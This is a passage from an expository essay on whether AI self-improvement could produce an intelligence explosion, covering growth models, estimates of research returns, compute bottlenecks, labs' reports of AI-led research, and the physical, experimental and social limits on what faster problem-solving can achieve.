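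- The generation times have a finite sum, $T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + \cdots < \infty$.
- $A_n$ eventually passes every finite level.

If the sum of the loop times is infinite, only finitely many loops can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount of ability. If the sum is finite, infinitely many loops fit into a finite time, but the result is unspectacular if ability has a ceiling.

Large improvements in each loop do not produce a singularity if the loops stay long. Suppose each loop takes a year and squares ability, so that it goes from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. Ability grows much faster than exponentially, but it is still finite at every date. Even loops that shrink towards zero may not be enough. Loops of 1 year, ½ year, ⅓ year, ¼ year and so on have a total length that grows without limit, so they never produce a singularity. Loops of 1 year, ½ year, ¼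 year, ⅛ year and so on add up to two years, and then a fixed improvement in every loop is enough. Ord concludes that a singularity depends mainly on how fast the loop shortens.

Generation time differs from doubling time. If a model takes three months to train and is four times as efficient as its predecessor, efficiency has doubled every six weeks, but the generation time is still three months. The floor in the table applied to doubling time, which is a stricter limit. With a floor only on generation time, growth could stay faster than exponential as long as each generation brought a bigger gain than the last.

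The minimum time for each round of improvement depends on what is being improved. An agent can rewrite the software around it (its scaffold) in seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Training a new model from scratch takes months, and Chan and colleagues say the longest runs can take three months or more. Companies can shorten this loop by training an existing model further or by making training more efficient, but nobody knows how much either method can shorten it. Replacing the machines that print chips takes decades.

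Ord therefore expects any intelligence explosion to go through three phases. At first, growth is faster than exponential because AI takes over more of the research and the loop gets shorter. Once the loop cannot get any shorter, growth becomes exponential at machine speed, then levels off as improvements run out. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

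The theorem also limits what anyone can learn from a few years of data. If a measure of ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, its growth would be faster than exponential, but there would still be no singularity if the pattern continued. Whether there is a singularity depends on later growth, which cannot be determined from early measurements.

### Estimates of r

The best-known estimates of $r$ for AI software come from Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their central values for three fields of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, so growth would speed up if AI took over all the research and nothing else limited progress. But the 90% intervals, as listed by Chan and colleagues, are wide: 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last excludes values below 1.

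Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how quickly research would speed up. The average values for the three fields are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{-0.39}$, or about 76%, as long as the one before. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the present rate. Progress is more than ten times as fast after nine doublings, and the time needed is

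$$4.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.76^9}{1 - 0.76} \approx 17 \text{ months}$$

A year's progress at today's rate would then take about five weeks.

However, this calculation uses a $\lambda$ above 1, so doubling the number of researchers would more than double the speed of progress. In Jones's model, researchers get in each other's way, so doubling their number would less than double the speed. If $r$ stays the same but $\lambda$ is 1, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, it takes about 44 months, and efficiency has to rise more than ten-million-fold along the way. The data may suggest that progress would speed up, but they are a poor guide to how long people would have to respond, which could be anywhere from one to four years.

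Software may not have that much efficiency left to gain. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI can do all the research. It equates this to 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace, since the effective computing used to train AI has been rising about tenfold a year. Near the limit, $r$ has to fall below 1, so a software explosion could be very large and still end within a few years.

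The estimates also rest on weak data. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who published papers in a field, which misses work in neighbouring fields that also helped. Their data come from years when computing was growing rapidly, so some gains that look like better software may have needed the extra computing. That would make the estimate of $r$ too high for a company whose computing stays fixed. The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs the models. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after the main training run, and including them would raise $r$. Ho and Whitfill think the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise, and they want experiments.

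### Computing for experiments

Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of its models. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI researchers sharing the same computers would each have very little computing power.

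How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Economists often describe such a trade-off with this formula:

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$R$ is the overall research effort, $L$ is labour and $E$ is computing for experiments, each set to 1 today. If $\rho$ is 1, labour and computing can fully replace each other. If $\rho$ is negative, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so $R$ cannot exceed $2^{-1/\rho}$ while $E$ stays at 1. With $\rho = -0.2$ the limit is $2^5$, or 32, close to the thirtyfold limit that *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives for this value. With $\rho = -1$, unlimited labour would only double the pace. Depending on $\rho$, a bottleneck in computing can therefore rule out a singularity but still allow a huge acceleration, or it can rule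 out both.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this trade-off from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Their results depend on whether experiments must grow with the largest models. If they must, the data suggest that software improvements alone cannot cause an intelligence explosion. More efficient software doesn't remove this constraint, because it reduces the computing needed for the experiments and the final training run by the same proportion. If researchers can keep learning what they need from small experiments, the same data leave an explosion possible.

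There is evidence on both sides. Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that the software improvements that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and test. Another team found that methods for the main stage of training had been improving by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 for the largest. But researchers can already predict some properties of large models from very small ones, and better ways of doing this might save a great deal of computing. Companies may also have found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more computing every year. Cunningham and colleagues point out that nobody has had much reason to look for the best methods for a fixed amount of computing.

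An event at OpenAI in August suggests that computing is already scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the computing used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week after new security rules restricted experiments with them. Researchers offset about 85% of the fall by moving computing to other models, so they evidently had other experiments waiting.

Computing power has been growing too, with the world's stock of AI chips increasing about 3.3-fold a year. Companies can also spend the money they earn from better models on more chips. This second loop could keep progress accelerating when software improvements alone could not, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build.

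### A threshold of 15% for each point

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its models become slightly better. They frame the question this way to try to avoid guessing how labour and computing combine. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

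Their condition for AI progress to keep accelerating, without more people or more computing, is

$$r \times \varepsilon \times 6.5 > 1$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more ECI point. Cunningham and colleagues take $r$ to be 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The 6.5 comes from past models, which gained about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. They assume that a tenfold increase in efficiency would have the same effect.

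One more point requires software about 15% more efficient, since $1/6.5 \approx 0.15$. The next improvement is then harder to find, so with an $r$ of 1, the company needs 15% more research effort to keep up the same pace. Progress speeds up if the better model supplies more than that, and slows if it supplies less, unless the company adds people or chips to make up the difference.

To estimate how much productivity rises with each point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. They assume AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start. Anthropic's staff later said in a survey that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is $4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$, or 9% a point, well short of 15%.

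Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that the effect was closer to having staff work 1.55 times as fast, which would be less than 3% per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so the total rises by less than staff productivity does.

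But the gap is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on two other assumptions. The first is that $r$ is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central values of 1.2 to 1.9, the threshold would fall to between 13% and 8%, so 9% might be enough. Their values count only labour, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the result clearly depends on $r$, which nobody knows well. The second assumption is that the gains were spread evenly across the points. If most of the fourfold increase came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19%. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the effect of each point has probably been growing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

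### Fast progress in AI research and slow progress elsewhere

All of this could happen without AI becoming much more useful for anything else. Cunningham and colleagues divide a model's abilities into narrow ones, which help it improve AI software, and broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow abilities are part of the feedback loop, so if they are strong enough, software efficiency accelerates whatever happens to the broad ones.

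Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last, as in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Suppose also that the first doubling makes AI 10% better at planning clinical trials, the second 5%, the third 2.5%, and so on, because the models' main limitation is a lack of trial data. Efficiency then improves about 32% faster with each doubling, but progress in planning trials slows by about a third each time, since $0.5/0.76 \approx 0.66$, and levels off at a total gain of about 21%. For broad abilities to accelerate as well, each doubling would have to bring more than 76% of the benefit of the one before.

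This case combines a growth model with the partial transfer seen in training experiments. It would be most likely if improving AI software mainly required abilities whose results can be checked. Cunningham and colleagues expect a narrow acceleration to come first, covering mathematics and programming in general as well as AI research.

*State of play of AI progress*, an earlier article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, took the opposite view. It predicted that models would become more reliable at many tasks instead of superhuman at a few. The mathematical results of 2026 count against that prediction and make a narrow acceleration more plausible.

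Even the narrow loop may stall, because AI will help with some parts of AI research more than others. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the other still uses half of the original computing, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If software already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until somebody improves the harder part. The easier part is likely to be work that needs few resources to test, such as making a finished model run faster. A new kind of neural network is harder to test because its advantages may not appear until someone has trained a large model.

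An acceleration that starts out narrow could also spread to other fields. An AI system trying only to raise its test scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in fields where data are scarce. Such a method may not exist, but looking for it is AI research, so millions of AI systems working as researchers would have a better chance of finding it than a few thousand people.

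### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Chan and colleagues describe this as work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, and put the figure for March at 1%. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work, so the figure depends on how well those models judge this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish this figure, along with measures of how they oversee AI agents and what they use their computing for.

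The speedup from automation depends on how long the remaining work takes, not just on the share automated. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90%, it would go ten times as fast, so most of the acceleration would come from automating the last part. At Anthropic, Claude now writes so much code that human review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

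AI also changes which work a company does. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that this makes the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure. Anthropic's engineers, for instance, were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR (2026) suggests several reasons why research might not have sped up nearly as much. AI may write longer programs for the same job, or people may use it for low-stakes code they would never have written themselves, worth only 5% to 20% as much as normal code. If the extra code were worth 10% as much per line as the rest, eight times as much code would be worth only 1.7 times as much.

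Anthropic's estimates of the overall effect are more modest than its figures for code. In August, it said AI had made its internal research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR's note offers a guess that the company would reach a doubling once its researchers were about 3.5 times as productive, perhaps within a year or so. These judgements rest on little evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that by February Claude scored near the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to decide whether the model could replace junior researchers.

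OpenAI's 6 September report covers more of the research process. The company said it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at OpenAI's customer prices.

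A day of an agent's work isn't equivalent to a day of a person's, and OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably not speed up as much as these measures increase. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. One of the more convincing signs is that researchers ask other teams for much less technical help than they used to. One team has stopped holding its regular help sessions because agents can now solve many of the problems.

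Agents do much less of the decision-making. When OpenAI sorted their output by type of work, high-level planning was still a tiny fraction in August, although every category had grown since January. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, perhaps partly because of habit or policy. When Anthropic compared people's research decisions with Claude's, its Mythos Preview model made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. But that test was about the next step in an existing project, which is easier to judge than a new direction. In November, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful.

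Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly separates engineering, such as writing code and supervising training, from research. The published data are mostly about engineering. They show that AI has taken over much of it very quickly, but not how much faster the company finds important new ideas.

### What AI researchers expect

Researchers disagree about whether the remaining steps are difficult. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Most at the leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path from better programming to automated research, while academics were more likely to expect major obstacles. Only two of the 25 clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly.

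Each group had an explanation for the other's view. People at the companies said they had watched earlier objections turn out to be wrong, though some also mentioned that firm believers often leave academia to join these companies. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and so have a reason to exaggerate. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and found many of them through papers or workshops on related subjects, so the numbers are weak evidence about the whole profession. The interviews also predate most of the progress Anthropic and OpenAI have since reported.

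The two groups agreed more about where the difficulty lies. Fifteen people distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real problem was recognising good ideas, since AI can already produce plenty. People in 11 interviews mentioned limited computing power. These problems make each other worse, because a company that can't test every idea needs good judgement to choose which ones to test.

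Forecasts vary partly because they concern different events. In August 2025, METR asked experts and forecasters with strong records whether the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median forecaster 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without human help. These forecasts could all be reasonable, because if $r$ is below 1, or experiments need more computing than companies can buy, AI could do all the research on its successors and each one could still take longer to build than the last.

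## What problem-solving alone cannot supply

AI can improve AI software almost entirely inside computers, but most of the advances people want happen outside them. Whether a superhuman solver would bring those advances quickly depends on the argument's fourth premise, that unsolved problems are the main thing holding other advances back.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly rejects this premise in *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog The Technium. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. Kelly imagines that an AI smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, and argues that "not much" happens the next day. Curing cancer requires experiments on living cells, animals and people, and faster thinking doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism.

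In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes a middle position. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of something. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei suggests asking how much extra intelligence would help with each task, and what would run short once intelligence was plentiful. The shortage could be of information, physical time and materials, computing power, or people's consent.

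### Amdahl's law and weak links

Suppose a project takes 10 years, of which 4 are thinking and 6 are building and testing. If the thinking took no time at all, the project would still take 6 years, so it would go only 10/6, or 1.67, times as fast. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines that split a calculation among many processors. In general, if a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast, then

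$$\text{speed-up of the whole} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 0.4$, thinking ten times as fast gives a speed-up of 1.56, and thinking infinitely fast would raise that only to 1.67.

The calculation from Amdahl's law assumes that better thinking leaves the 6 years of building and testing unchanged. If better designs halved that time, the project would take 3 years and the speed-up would be 3.3. The law also covers only how long one project takes, not how many can run at once. A country that started a thousand of these projects instead of ten would still wait 6 years for the first results, but it would then get a hundred times as many.

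Economists extend the idea to whole economies with weak-link models, in which output depends mostly on the tasks that go worst. One version extends the formula for labour and computing in AI research to any number of tasks:

$$Y = \left(\sum_i w_i x_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here $x_i$ is the productivity of task $i$ relative to today, and $w_i$ is its weight. If $\rho = -1$ and the weights are shares of time, the formula is Amdahl's law, and if thinking has a weight of 0.4, making it unlimited raises output 1.67-fold. With the same weight, the gain is 2.8-fold at $\rho = -0.5$ and only 1.29-fold at $\rho = -2$. In the limit as $\rho$ goes to $-\infty$, output depends only on the slowest task and unlimited thinking adds nothing, as in the case of the pilots without planes.

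The history of computing gives weak-link models some support. While transistor counts grew 33-million-fold over half a century, output per person in the United States grew by only about 2% a year, no faster than in the two decades before. But this history may be a misleading guide, because a superhuman solver would take over many more kinds of work than computers did. Companies also respond to bottlenecks. If thinking became nearly free, they could ease the remaining ones by spending the savings on laboratories and equipment.

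### Information that nobody has

Kelly argues that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Amodei agrees. Particle physicists already have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, so a superintelligence could help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

In *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?*, the astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) makes a similar argument about that autumn's mathematical results. Mathematics has formal rules, whereas scientists usually have to observe something before they can try to explain it. Frank writes that AI can help design an experiment but cannot anticipate what a really new experiment will find. He adds that even Einstein's theories rested on years of other people's work with metal, glass and wires.

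But scientists sometimes have the data long before they have the explanation. By 1859, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein explained the extra drift in 1915, with general relativity. He needed other physicists' experiments on light and electricity, and mathematics that did not exist in 1859, but no new facts about Mercury. A better solver could have shortened the 56-year gap.

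A better solver may also need fewer experiments. This is one of the best replies to Kelly, though Amodei mentions it only in a footnote. Suppose one of 1,000 vials is contaminated, and a test takes a day and works even on a mixture of samples. Testing one vial at a time may take 999 days. But a test on mixed samples from half the vials shows which half contains the contaminated one, so halving the group each day finds it within ten days.

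The tester can do better still by numbering the vials from 0 to 999 in binary, which takes ten digits. The tester makes one mixture for each digit, combining samples from every vial whose number has a 1 in that place. After one day, the ten results give the number of the contaminated vial. Fewer than ten tests cannot guarantee success, because nine yes-or-no results distinguish only $2^9 = 512$ possibilities.

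Good thinking therefore saves a great many experiments here, but cannot eliminate them. The savings are unusually large because the tester knows all the possibilities beforehand and the test is never wrong, and biologists rarely have either advantage.

### An enzyme system with no known function

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that depended on data other people had already collected. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes how Claude agents studied reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, by searching DNA databases with only high-level direction from scientists.

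Biologists usually search such databases with software that sorts sequences by features chosen in advance, so it misses oddities nobody anticipated. Human experts can notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues tested whether language models could do both. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

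One of the 20 comes from viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene sits beside a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Yoon and colleagues report that Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA directly.

In the laboratory, scientists then found that when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the row of repeats produces separate RNA molecules. This suggests that the repeats do something, but in early October nobody knew what, and Anthropic still described their function as unknown when it updated its announcement on 28 October. There is no evidence that the system can edit genes. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told reporters that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge.

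Another biologist, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, may have found the pattern first. He had kept unpublished work on these systems in a private Claude account. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, quotes him calling it "essentially the same finding". Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them (The Irish Times, *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the matter while Mestre's work remains unpublished.

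The dispute affects how much credit the agents deserve, but on either account the discovery depended on noticing a pattern that was already in the databases, which the agents could do very quickly. But to find out what the system does, scientists need information that is not in any database.

Even recorded information can be hard to use. Biological databases contain several versions of the same genome and inconsistent labels, and an agent that takes coordinates from the wrong version may invalidate the rest of its analysis. In an article on agents in biology, Anthropic reports that a better retrieval tool raised agents' accuracy to nearly 100%, which suggests that most of the mistakes came from poor access to data rather than poor reasoning.

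### A year takes a year

Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI to discover it, and has said that finding a target in the body and a molecule to act on it took about 18 months. The company chose the molecule in early 2021.

The drug entered the last stage of testing, a Phase 3 trial, in September 2026. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), doctors at 47 centres in China plan to enrol 320 patients and give them either the drug or a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. The main measure is how much the patients' lung capacity declines over 52 weeks. The lead investigator expects approval in three to four years if all goes well, according to Insilico Medicine (2026).

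If approval comes around 2030, the whole process will have taken about ten and a half years, including about one and a half to find the molecule. By Amdahl's law, finding it instantly would have made the process only about 1.17 times as fast. AI had probably already shortened the search, since drug companies often need several years to find a molecule, but most of the remaining time is spent on testing.

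Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports part of this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect by the usual standard, a simple trial needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

patients in each group, where $\Delta$ is the average benefit and $\sigma$ measures how much patients vary. If the benefit is a quarter of $\sigma$, each group needs 256 patients. A drug that works twice as well needs only 64, and one that works four times as well needs 16. Doctors can enrol 32 patients much sooner than 512, and regulators approve very effective treatments faster. Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months.

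However, a trial that measures a year's decline still takes a year after the last patient joins, even with only 32 patients. To shorten it, researchers would need an earlier sign that reliably predicts the decline, and long trials to establish that it does. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, said AI could not speed up clinical trials. He and Amodei can both be right, since AI might supply drugs that need smaller trials without being able to speed up any particular trial.

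AI could also help by reducing failures. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach the market. If better predictions raised the success rate from 10% to 50%, the same number of trials would produce five times as many drugs, although each would still take as long.

Early laboratory work shows the same difference between needing fewer tests and making tests faster. A binder is a small protein that attaches to a chosen target, as many drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of Claude's designs worked across 15 targets. The typical rate in the field is 10% to 15%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. For a 95% chance that at least one design works, a laboratory must test 23 designs at a 12.5% success rate, the middle of that range, but only 14 at 20%. Laboratories test many designs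 at once, so testing fewer saves money more than time, and the tests still take weeks.

Claude's success rate also ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target, and where it is close to 0%, testing more designs of the same kind doesn't help. Even a good binder is still far from being a medicine. Adaptyv Bio, one of the two firms that tested the designs, answered "Well no, not yet" to the question of whether AI can now solve all diseases.

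### Problems that no solver can solve

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can always determine whether another program will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose a program $H$ could do this. Anyone could then write a second program, $D$, which reads the text of a program and uses $H$ to determine whether that program would stop if given its own text. $D$ then does the opposite, running forever if $H$ outputs "stops" and stopping if $H$ outputs "runs forever".

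When $D$ is given its own text, it runs forever if $H$ outputs that $D$ stops, and it stops if $H$ outputs that $D$ runs forever. $H$ is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. Computer scientists call a problem like this undecidable.

Turing's proof applies to every AI system that runs on a computer, however intelligent. But it only rules out a single method that works for all programs, so a solver can still settle many particular cases. Similarly, Turing and the logician Alonzo Church proved that no method can decide, for every statement in formal logic, whether it has a proof. Particular statements can still be proved, as Claude and Alpöge did with the Riemann hypothesis.

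Some games also have limits that no skill can overcome. Researchers at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake, so even a perfect player cannot beat another perfect player. A roulette wheel with one zero has 37 slots, and a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so the player loses an average of 1/37 of the stake, or 2.7%, under any betting system. In 1961, though, the mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a small computer that used information betting systems ignore, the speed of the ball and the wheel, to predict roughly where the ball would land.

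When equally good solvers compete, each side's extra skill may cancel the other's. If two companies use the same model to win customers from each other, they can't both gain market share, though customers may benefit from the competition.

### Chaos and hurricanes

Chaotic systems set another kind of limit. In these systems, small errors grow exponentially. If an initial error $e_0$ doubles every $\tau$ days, and a forecast becomes useless when its error reaches $E$, the forecast is useful for

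$$T = \tau \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

days. Suppose errors double every day and a forecast is useless once its error is 1,000 times the initial one. It will last about ten days. Halving the initial error adds only one day, and measurements a thousand times more accurate would only extend the forecast to 20 days. As Amodei notes, even a huge increase in computing power therefore buys little extra foresight. In the real atmosphere, errors at small scales grow even faster, and meteorologists usually put the limit for day-to-day weather at about two weeks.

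But forecasters may be well short of such a limit. In the 2025 season, the US National Hurricane Center began using an AI model from Google DeepMind. It predicted storms' paths better than the conventional models, which simulate atmospheric physics, and also predicted storms' strength very well.

The model made these gains without a new network of satellites. It learned from decades of recorded weather and uses much the same observations as other forecasting systems. Those systems must therefore have been losing accuracy for reasons other than chaos, such as simplified physics, and failing to use patterns in the records.

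Weather is an especially favourable case. Governments have paid for detailed measurements for decades, and forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Developers can also test a new model on thousands of past storms without putting anybody at risk. Medicine has no comparable hour-by-hour record of what happens inside patients' bodies when they take a drug that nobody has taken before.

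### Limits on computing

Some limits on computation are theorems, so no method can beat them. For example, five names can be in $5! = 120$ different orders. Each comparison of two names has two possible results, so six comparisons can distinguish at most $2^6 = 64$ orders. Sorting five names by comparing pairs must therefore sometimes take at least seven comparisons, even for a future AI.

Even a proved limit applies only to the methods that the theorem covers, so a solver may find another method that avoids it. For example, if the items to be sorted are whole numbers from 1 to 100, a program can put each into a numbered pile and then collect the piles in order, without comparing any two items.

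Most of the limits that matter in practice are only conjectured. Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, for example, although most experts believe it. Computer scientists believe that some problems have no fast solution method because many able people have looked for one and failed. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had this kind of support for 27 years before AI refuted it. Those years of failure were good evidence that people would find the problem hard, but weaker evidence that no method existed. As solvers get better than people at searching, past human failure becomes a less reliable guide to what is impossible.

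But the refutation did not make any real puzzle easier to solve, so a conjectured limit can be false in theory and still describe fairly well what computers can do.

The theory can also mislead in the other direction, because it usually concerns the hardest puzzles of each size. Many of the puzzles engineers need to solve are much easier, and existing programs handle some with millions of conditions. The computer scientist Bart Selman nevertheless hoped to use the theory to work out where machine reasoning would advance first, according to *Machine Reasoning and the Rise of Artificial General Intelligences* (Creighton, 2018). By the theory's standards, proving theorems is among the hardest tasks and counting the mugs in a photograph is trivial. Eight years later, AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis but still makes mistakes when counting mugs in photographs.

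### Consent and cooperation

Rentosertib's trial needs 320 volunteers who know that they may take a placebo for a year. A solver could find suitable patients faster, but they would still have to agree to take part. Many other advances depend on permission from people who did not ask for them, such as the neighbours of a proposed power station.

Amodei lists nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators as technologies that work but have had much less effect than they could have, because of regulation or misplaced fears. He thinks medicine does unusually well, since people generally use new drugs once they exist. That is truer in rich countries than in poor ones, and even a cheap and effective vaccine, such as the one for measles, may not reach everyone.

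Sometimes no agreement is possible. Suppose two countries claim the same territory, and one will accept no less than 60% while the other will accept no less than 50%. No division satisfies both, however skilled the negotiator. A good mediator might still bring in something the two sides value differently, such as water rights or money, and a superhuman solver could be very good at this.

Hidden information is harder to overcome. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of an object. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever both would benefit, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. Each side gains by pretending to care less about the deal than it does, so some good deals fail. Peace negotiations have the same difficulty, and a more intelligent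 mediator cannot remove it without learning what each side is hiding.

A solver might be persuasive enough to get agreement anyway. If people refuse a vaccine because they have heard something false about it, a clearer explanation solves the problem. If they refuse a dam because it would flood their homes, the solution is a better plan or fair compensation. Talking them into accepting the flood would end their opposition without solving the problem.

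### How much ten times the talent would bring

Amodei guesses that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, running in millions of copies, could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in a single year, because some experiments have to follow one another. If a cure takes five rounds of experiments, each lasting a year and depending on the one before, it takes five years however many laboratories work on it. But a thousand laboratories can work on a thousand cures during those five years.

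Amodei bases his estimate on how biology has advanced so far. He thinks that more than half of all progress comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, and many of their projects cost little. He concludes that talent is scarcer than money or equipment, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

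These reasons are suggestive but not strong. Researchers who have made one discovery find it easier to get money, equipment and able colleagues, so repeated success doesn't depend on talent alone. Easy discoveries may run out sooner if AI makes them ten times as fast. Amodei is also estimating the value of intelligence, which his company sells.

Amodei's best example is CRISPR. Biologists have known about the CRISPR repeats in bacterial DNA since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use the system to edit genes. Amodei takes the delay as a sign that nobody had made the connection. He is partly right, but for much of that time biologists also lacked data. In 2005, several groups reported that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which suggested that the system was a defence against infection. They could find these matches only because databases by then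 held enough viral DNA. Other biologists then had to do experiments to confirm the defence and learn how it cuts DNA.

A superhuman solver in 1990 would probably have shortened those 25 years considerably by proposing the right experiments and asking for the right viruses to be sequenced, but it could not have found the answer in the databases of the time. Kelly also expects AI to speed up discovery, perhaps significantly, so the disagreement is mainly about how many rounds of experiments a cure would still need. If a disease takes a year to show whether a drug is working, each extra round can add a year.

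## What would follow, depending on how general the ability is

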